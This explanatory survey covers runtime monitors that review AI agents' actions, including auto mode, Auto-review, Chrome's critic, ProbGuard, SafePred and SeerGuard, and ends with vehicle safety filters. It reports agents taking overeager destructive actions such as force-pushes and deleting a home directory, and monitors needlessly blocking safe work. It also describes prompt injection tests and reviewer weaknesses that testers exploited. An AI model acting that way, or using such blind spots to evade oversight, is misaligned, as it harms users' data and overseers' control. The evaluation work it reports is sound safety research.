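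Treating the user's messages as the source of authority causes a problem when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so every step the second agent takes looks authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction when the first agent delegates, while the reviewer can still compare it with the real user's messages.

### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

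Auto mode reviews an action in up to two stages. In the first, the reviewer answers yes or no in a single token (the smallest unit of text that a model produces), under instructions to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the reviewer clears it. Otherwise, the same model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason before deciding. The two prompts differ only at the end, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

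In March 2026 Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both together.

| | False alarms (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It can clear false alarms, but it cannot catch anything the first stage missed, and it adds a miss whenever it releases an action that should have stayed blocked. Based on the percentages, it released about 95% of the safe actions that the first stage had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones.

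The 17% figure is based on nine misses in only 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval also does not account for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

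The figures also describe an earlier version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer in March. The reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default, with a longer list of blocks, and Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but safe actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose an organization's agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. That danger rate, one in a thousand, is an assumption for the sake of the example. Applying auto mode's March rates gives these counts:

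| Candidate actions | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Safe | about 400 | about 99,500 | 99,900 |

Of about 483 blocks, only 83 are correct, or roughly one in six.

The first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would also block nearly 8,500 safe ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 8,100 of those mistaken refusals and lets about 10 more dangerous actions through, which is nearly 800 fewer refusals for each additional miss. That looks like a good tradeoff for everyday programming, but the first stage alone might be better for an agent with access to a production database, where one miss could do more harm than 800 needless refusals.

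These counts combine rates from two different datasets, and another organization's agents may behave differently from those of Anthropic's staff. Still, they show why the number of denials is poor evidence that a monitor works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is working. At base rates like these, most of those denials could be false alarms.

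### Danger recognized, consent misjudged

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of code changes awaiting approval), and the agent might propose a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The reviewer recognized the force-push as destructive but accepted the request as permission for it. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

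The current documentation arranges the reviewer's rules in four levels to make consent more definite:

- Hard blocks apply whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data outside the trusted environment.
- Soft blocks cover destructive actions that a user might legitimately want.
- Listed exceptions override soft blocks.
- A user's explicit request also overrides soft blocks, if it directly and specifically describes the action.

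Under the last level, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The reviewer still has to apply that distinction to wording no one anticipated, so the levels make errors less likely but don't eliminate them.

A user can also set limits in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any push until the user lifts the restriction. Claude Code doesn't store that limit as a rule, so the reviewer has to find it by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, the software may condense older messages to save space and lose the one that set the limit. Anthropic recommends adding a deny rule when the limit must hold.

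A stricter reviewer would more often block actions that are allowed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether reviewers allow actions that someone has authorized. One version, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, blocked every forbidden effect but also rejected lawful requests in every run. The paper recommends that developers list lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and discard any change that makes the reviewer reject one of them, even if its average score improves.

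### Auto-review: review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's agent Codex normally runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It must request permission to do anything else. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of making Codex stop and wait for the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who reviews a request but gives Codex no new permissions.

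The sandbox's limits therefore determine which actions the reviewer has to judge. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

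Auto-review's reviewer reads more than auto mode's. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the request itself, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, though it seldom does. Because it sees tool outputs, it could trace job abc123 to the query that returned it, but text planted in a web page can also reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

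Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, with synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. In prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data, it denied 99.3%. The rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they often agreed with its assessment that the cases it allowed weren't serious. Testers who tried to mislead the reviewer sometimes succeeded, and the researchers don't expect such a system to provide guarantees.

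The sandbox and the reviewer protect only users who leave them on. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the model had tried to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory. He said this happened most often with full access enabled and both the sandbox and Auto-review off, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). This suggests that the two layers help, but the statement doesn't include how many sessions ran in each mode, so we can't tell how much.

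### Why the two companies' error rates don't compare

The miss rates of 9.7% for Auto-review and 17% for auto mode come from different types of cases, so they don't establish that Auto-review is safer. OpenAI's researchers constructed their dangerous cases, while Anthropic's 52 arose in real work. Auto mode's own miss rate varied with the type of case. It missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to leak data.

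The false alarm figures measure different things. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample that users had approved, so it denied 0.9%. Across all actions, including the many that stayed inside the sandbox, it denied 0.07%. Auto-review's denial rate is therefore about twice auto mode's by the first measure and several times lower by the second. A user's approval is also weak evidence that an action was safe, because people approve actions readily.

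The snapshot of 720 requests contains no independent judgment of which requests were dangerous, so the seven denials could include false alarms and the 713 approvals could include misses.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

A browsing agent reads web pages that anyone could have written, including reviews and advertisements, so prompt injection is a bigger threat to it than to most coding agents. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's response. One model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes the next step. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether that step serves the user's stated goal and can veto the step if it doesn't.

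The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page content. If the user wants a T-shirt and the planner proposes to add one to the shopping cart, the critic should approve. If text hidden in a product review leads the planner to propose a bank transfer, the critic, which hasn't read the review, can reject the transfer because it is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. A variant of the critic also checks whether a website is relevant to the task before the agent can visit it.

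This is the narrowest input of the three designs, and Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, though also a simpler job. It should be good at catching actions unrelated to the task, but it would have much less basis for noticing that the agent had chosen the wrong T-shirt or that a page had steered it to a fraudulent seller. Keeping page content from the critic prevents only direct manipulation, because the planner still chooses the action that the metadata describe, and a page may have hijacked the planner. Chrome also prompts the user to confirm purchases, payments and messages. Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so the case for its benefit rests on reasoning about the design.

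### Auto mode against human testers

An imperfect reviewer can still improve on the person it replaces. In a test by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

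Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, but allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level.

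The testers probably did worse than people with something to lose would, because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and had little reason to be suspicious of a prompt. A careful engineer working on a live system might refuse far more commands. The study also included only clearly dangerous commands, whereas auto mode's typical miss involves an action whose permission is unclear, and it didn't measure false alarms. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that won it. The gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that auto mode very likely beats inattentive clicking, but the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

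Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some or all of the difference.

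In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. Prompt injection worries him more than accidental damage. His example is a software package whose instructions include running a second, malicious package before the tests, and he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against that.

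### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. On the separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

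The second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without it. The effect of a protective layer was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

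Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode where it is weakest, soon after its release. They wrote 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones, partly because more than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project, which skip review. But among the 160 actions the reviewer examined, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

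So the reviewer blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones. On these tasks, it separated the two no better than chance. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the 17% figure, because their requests were deliberately ambiguous and Anthropic's cases came from real work. The result fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the reviewer's main weakness is deciding what the user has authorized. The result predates the later changes to the reviewer.

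Wu and colleagues found a second weakness, unrelated to consent. A user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what this deletes. The command removes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish the two cases, because both are the same in each project.

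Their benchmark contains 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe version in which the same request and command run a harmless tool. They ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. On a broader benchmark, where the danger was often easier to recognize from the text, the figure was 14.8%.

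Showing a reviewer more of the conversation reduced harm but also led it to block more of the safe twins. When a reviewer built by Wu and colleagues read only the command, harm occurred in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. When it read the full dialogue, including shortened tool outputs, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's reviewer with one that also received a report of what the command had done in a disposable copy of the project. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the new reviewer blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins.

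## Monitors that predict what an action will lead to

Running a command in a disposable copy shows its immediate effect, but some actions cause harm only in combination with what happens later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is cooking dinner when it gets a second task, such as fetching a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither turning on the stove nor walking to the porch breaks this rule by itself. The robot breaks it when the ten minutes run out, and at that moment there may be no proposed action for a monitor to block.

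A monitor that predicts violations could intervene while the robot is still at the kitchen door. It could stop the task, ask the user, or warn the agent so that it turns off the stove first. To do this, the monitor must estimate how likely the current situation is to end in a violation. ProbGuard bases this estimate on records of the agent's earlier runs, while other systems get it from a language model.

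### Estimating risk from recorded runs

ProbGuard, called Pro2Guard in its first version, comes from the group that built AgentSpec. A domain expert chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety. For the stove rule, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether its time away has reached the limit. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. A program converts every recorded run into a sequence of these states and counts how often one follows another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, a probability of about 17%.

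With few recordings, some possible moves never appear, and plain counting would give them a probability of zero. ProbGuard can correct for this by adding a small constant α to the count of every possible move:

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + α) / (n(s) + kα)

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from state s to state s′, n(s) is the total number of moves out of s, and k is the number of states that can follow s. Impossible moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, keep a probability of zero.

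The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current one. Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s:

- p(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- p(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state
- p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · p(s′) otherwise, summing over the possible next states s′

Each state has one equation, so a program can solve them all in advance and the monitor only has to look up the answer. The last line resembles the risk formula for shields, but a shield assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next state on, while ProbGuard assumes it will keep behaving as it did in the recordings. So a shield would let the robot walk to the porch if it could still get back in time, whereas ProbGuard would intervene if the robot usually doesn't.

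### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the robot is cooking (state A). With probability 0.3, it leaves the kitchen with the stove on (state B). Otherwise, the run ends safely. From B, the run ends in a violation with probability 0.5 and safely otherwise.

- p(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- p(A) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15

Two monitors with different thresholds would do the following over 100 such runs, of which 15 would end in a violation if nobody intervened.

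| Intervene when risk exceeds | First intervention | Runs interrupted | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | At B | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 | At A | 100 | 85 |

The lower threshold gives one extra step of warning but causes 70 more needless interruptions. That may be worthwhile, but only if the robot can no longer turn back at B.

The equations also cover runs that return to an earlier state. If the robot went back to A in the half of cases where B doesn't lead to a violation, then p(A) = 0.3 · p(B) and p(B) = 0.5 + 0.5 · p(A). The risks rise to about 0.18 at A and 0.59 at B, because each return to A gives the robot another chance to move to B.

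### ProbGuard's results

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o mini. Their threshold of 0.9 was the minimum probability of staying safe, which means a maximum risk of 0.1.

| Response | Maximum risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the task | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the task | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
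| Stop the task | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the task | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it revise | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents nearly all unsafe runs but also prevents the agent from completing most tasks. A warning at the same threshold preserves far more of the agent's usefulness but leaves about a third of the violations. The paper's first version also reported that with AgentSpec's rules, 19.8% of runs on these tasks were unsafe and completion was unchanged at 59.4%. Ordinary rules therefore halved the violations without reducing task completion, and forecasting reduced violations further only when the agent completed fewer tasks.

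In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead when the maximum allowed risk was set to 0.7, and it raised no alarms on safe runs. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of the safe runs. At 0.3 it flagged all of them, and this setting also produced the longest warning in the paper, 38.7 seconds. That warning time is weak evidence that ProbGuard can predict violations so far ahead, because a monitor that always raises the alarm will also raise it early.

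Part of the problem may be that the estimated risks are close together. In a difficult left-turn scenario, the model estimated the collision risk at 47% when the road ahead was clear and the car was barely moving, and at 57% when a vehicle with priority was ahead. A limit of 30% would flag both situations.

The estimates are also limited by the chosen facts. In the stove example, a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same abstract state as one that has been away for nine, so ProbGuard assigns both the same risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs to be 95% confident that an estimated risk is within 0.1 of the true one, but they used 30 per scenario. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover their experiments. Checking is fast, however, taking under 50 milliseconds per decision for the household agent and about 100 for the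 car.

### SafePred: forecasts for computer use

When an agent operates a whole desktop, nobody can list in advance the few facts that matter. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that was setting up a Python project and tried to change the version of Python that the operating system uses. The change would get the project running but break the package manager and other services that depend on the old version, and the repair might require reinstalling the system.

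SafePred uses a language model as its world model. For each candidate action, the model receives a text description of the screen, the action, the user's task, the safety policies, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps. In a single response it then:

1. predicts what will change on the screen immediately;
2. describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task or does something irreversible;
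3. lists the policies that the action would violate and gives a risk score;
4. suggests a safer alternative if there is a violation.

The model describes the long-term effect in general terms instead of simulating each later step, because simulated screens gradually diverge from what would really happen. The action runs if its risk is within the threshold. Otherwise, the agent receives the advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts. In one case, an agent was about to enter a placeholder password at an administrator prompt, but after receiving the advice, it waited for the user to type the real one.

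The tests used a GPT-4o agent on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and on WASP, which plants instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. Some of the OS-Harm tasks also contain planted instructions, while others could lead the agent to make mistakes of its own. The main comparison was HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against policies and gives feedback but does not predict what the actions will lead to. Both guardrails ran on Qwen3-Max.

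| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: safe success rate | WASP: followed policy | WASP: safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 23.0% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

These gains are large, but it isn't clear how much prediction contributes to them. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, which forecasting is meant to catch. The agent followed policy in 41 of them without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. When SafePred's long-term forecast was removed, the number fell back to about 41, so the direct evidence that long-term forecasting helps comes from three tasks. With a generic safety prompt, the agent also followed policy in all 44, but it completed only one of the tasks.

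In a separate test, each guardrail labeled recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Since their accuracy was so close, SafePred's much higher success rate on WASP probably comes more from its advice and revised plans than from better recognition of unsafe actions.

SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per OS-Harm task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the time. *DreamGuard* (2026) also objects to the overhead of guardrails that use a language model to look ahead, because it recurs with every action. A smaller world model would use less compute, but with SafePred's 8-billion-parameter version the safe success rate was only 23%, one point higher than with no guardrail. That version's training examples also came from OS-Harm, the benchmark Chen and colleagues then tested it on.

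### SeerGuard: forecasts on a phone

A phone agent taps on live apps, where a single tap can complete a purchase. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a guard model that first screens the user's instruction and refuses it if it is openly harmful. The model then takes each candidate action with a screenshot and produces a written description of the next screen, a safe or unsafe label, and a short reason. It describes the next screen in text because generating an image would take more computation and add little that matters for safety. An unsafe label ends the task with a refusal, so the agent gets no chance to revise its action.

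Because recordings of harmful phone use are scarce, Yu and colleagues trained the model partly on invented descriptions of safe and unsafe actions in 100 popular apps. In one test, a post in a photo app contained an instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. The same model without this training labelled opening the trading app as safe, while the trained version labelled it unsafe and ended the task.

MobileSafetyBench contains 150 high-risk tasks, which the agent should refuse, and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues report weighted scores, which can be used to calculate the underlying shares.

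| Agent, without → with SeerGuard | High-risk tasks carried out | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions. But the two stronger agents failed to finish more than a quarter of the harmless tasks they would have finished without it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "minimal usability loss".

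Results on a second benchmark suggest that false alarms are the cause. On 204 complete recordings of phone sessions, half of them unsafe, the guard model missed 21% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 40% of the safe ones. It could examine the whole session, which should be easier than judging an action in advance. In a test of its forecasts, it correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83% for people. Each action check took about 1.7 seconds.

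### When a forecast doesn't make the agent safer

To make an agent safer, a forecast has to enter the agent's decision, be correct, and change what the agent does. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these stages separately. To test the first, they compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could request one, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the forecast. The gate sent blocked actions back for revision, as SafePred does. In the main tests, the same language model was both the agent and the world model that made the forecasts.

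HarnessAudit, their benchmark of digital workflows, scores agents from 0 to 100 on how well they respect limits on tools, files and information sharing. The figures for IS-Bench, which uses household tasks, are the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent model | Workflow safety: none / optional / gate | Household safe success: none / optional / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
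| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

The gate improved workflow safety for all four models but raised safe success in the household tasks for only one. It also lowered workflow completion by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, and multiplied token use by 6.3 in the workflows and 3.2 in the household tasks.

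Optional forecasts helped little. Agents requested one in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After a workflow forecast, agents nearly always changed their next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was between 0% and 20%.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the forecasts were correct by having seven models predict which steps in recorded runs would be risky, up to six steps ahead. Accuracy was often high because most steps are safe. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a model that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate but misses every risk. The models often caught only a small share of the risky steps, and for several models that share dropped sharply after the first step.

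Zhao and colleagues' test is harder than the task a monitor has to do, though. The model must predict whether one particular later step will be risky, so if it predicts a violation at step three and the violation comes at step four, it is marked wrong. ProbGuard's reachability calculation estimates only whether a violation will ever occur. A model could do badly on the test and still give a useful early warning.

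At the last stage, the content of the forecast may or may not affect the decision. Zhao and colleagues replaced the gate's explanations with unrelated text but kept its verdicts. For Qwen3.5-27B, workflow safety rose slightly, from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate could still block actions based on its original verdicts, so it isn't surprising that safety held up, though Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that safety gains don't depend on agents using the forecast's content. The fall in completion suggests that the explanations had helped the agent find acceptable alternatives. When they also reversed the verdicts, the safety score was 90.1 and the completion score was 13.7. The agent broke few rules because it got almost nothing done.

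They also replaced the forecast with the real result of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. This barely changed workflow safety for Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's score from 72.2 to 82.4. Apparently, poor forecasts had lowered Gemini's score, while the other two models had some other problem. Wu and colleagues had much more success with disposable copies, but the dangerous commands they tested caused harm immediately. In a long workflow, an agent can still break a rule several steps after an action that appeared safe when tested.

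One household run failed at more than one stage. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model identified the same hazard but put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the agent poured the water.

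## Trajectory filters with a safe fallback in vehicles and robots

A car keeps moving while its software looks for a safe alternative, whereas a household robot can stand still. Engineers have therefore developed checks for vehicles and robots that have a safe manoeuvre ready before they reject a proposed action.

### Autoware's trajectory validator

Autoware is open-source software for self-driving vehicles. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes a design in which one or more planners propose candidate trajectories, here paths with speeds for the next few seconds. A selector then discards the unsafe ones and picks one of the rest. The part that discards them is the trajectory validator. Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* documents an early version with four checks:

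| Check | Candidates it drops (default settings) |
|---|---|
| Data validity | Those with missing or infinite numbers, inconsistent timestamps, or too few points |
| Lane keeping | Those that leave every lane within 3 seconds |
| Collision risk | Those whose time to collision with a predicted object falls below 2 seconds, looking 3 seconds ahead |
| Vehicle limits | Those that exceed 16.7 m/s, 5 m/s² of acceleration or braking, or the steering limits |

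Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* checks candidate trajectories every 100 milliseconds, applying the same checks to those from main and backup planners. A failed check removes a candidate only if the developer has listed that check as enforced. The remaining candidates are then ranked on criteria such as progress and comfort.

The current validator no longer includes the time-to-collision check. According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, the built-in checks now cover vehicle limits, road edges that the vehicle must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. Autoware's ranking package can still score candidates by time to collision. But ranking only orders the candidates, so it would still put one first even if all of them led to a collision.

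Autoware 2.0.0 contains the selector's code but doesn't launch it yet. Instead, a simpler component called the *Planning Validator* checks the single trajectory that the active planner sends. Developers can configure it to pass on an invalid trajectory unchanged, repeat the last valid one, or repeat the last valid one while braking gently. By default, it passes on the invalid trajectory, so it raises an error but blocks nothing. The gentle braking is too weak for an emergency stop, because at the default deceleration of 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s would need at least 200 metres to stop.

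### Accepting a candidate only if the car can still stop

A filter that only discards candidate plans may have none left. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) avoids this problem in a planner for roads where the car can't see everything. The car acts on a plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, whatever surrounding road users could do by then. If no plan qualifies, it carries out the fallback it found at the previous step.

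Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s², and a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 400/12 ≈ 33.3 metres. The planner proposes two candidate trajectories for the next half second.

| Candidate | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
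| Hold speed | 20 m/s | 30 m | 33.3 m | Reject |
| Brake | 17 m/s | 30.75 m | 24.1 m | Accept |

Neither candidate hits anything during the half second, so a filter that checked only that period for collisions would accept both. The fallback rule rejects the first because braking afterward could not prevent a collision.

The rule doesn't force the car to brake earlier than necessary. If the planner proposed 0.1-second steps instead, the car could hold its speed for three of them, leaving 34 metres, and would have to brake on the fourth.

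A fixed time-to-collision threshold only approximates this rule, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 20 m/s, a threshold of 2 seconds corresponds to 40 metres, which is enough to stop. At 30 m/s it corresponds to 60 metres, but the car needs 75 metres to stop.

The example also assumes that the brakes respond instantly. Autoware's *Boundary Departure Checker*, which uses a braking-distance test to keep vehicles from crossing the edge of the road, assumes a delay of 1 second and a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s². With those figures, the car would travel 20 metres before slowing and another 50 while braking. It could not stop in time from 40 metres away, so the rule would have to trigger braking at least 30 metres earlier.

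### Why the rule keeps the system safe

Call a state recoverable if the fallback leads from it to a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, without passing through an unsafe state on the way. For the car, that final state might be a standstill in front of the obstacle. If the current state is recoverable, there are two cases:

1. The check accepts a candidate. The next state is recoverable, because the check required it to be.
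2. The check accepts none. The system takes the next step of its fallback, which leaves it further along the same safe path, so the next state is recoverable too.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it therefore stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe. The proof is by induction and doesn't depend on how good the candidates are, so a poor planner makes the car stop often but can't make it unsafe.

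The proof depends on three other assumptions. First, the system must begin with a valid fallback, because otherwise the second case has nothing to fall back on. Second, the model used in the check must be exact or err towards caution. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the manoeuvre that the check accepted in the example needs 50 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Third, when *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* calculates where other road users could go, it assumes that they obey traffic rules. Without this assumption, remote possibilities could leave the car unable to move, but with it the proof doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

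The third assumption is that disturbances, such as gusts of wind, stay within a known bound. Some systems estimate the bound while they run, to avoid needless caution. Könighofer and colleagues note that such a system can become temporarily unsafe when disturbances suddenly increase.

Finding a valid fallback quickly is difficult. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, calls this a primary challenge and says that early methods, which calculated sets of states where a vehicle could stay safe forever, were usually too slow to use while driving. In indoor robot experiments, *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) needed about 100 milliseconds to generate and verify each new plan, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 2 metres.

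An unverified fallback doesn't support the proof. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes when it has no acceptable trajectory, but the braking doesn't have to pass the check applied to candidate trajectories. Braking is probably the best choice at that point, but it may come too late, as it would for the car that held its speed for half a second.

### From Simplex to model predictive shielding

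Switching to a trusted controller is an older idea, known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Lui Sha supervised, traces it to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers pair a capable controller with a simple one so that the system stays as safe as the simple one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor watches for an imminent safety violation and a switch then hands control to the backup controller. The engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance, relying on checks while the system runs.

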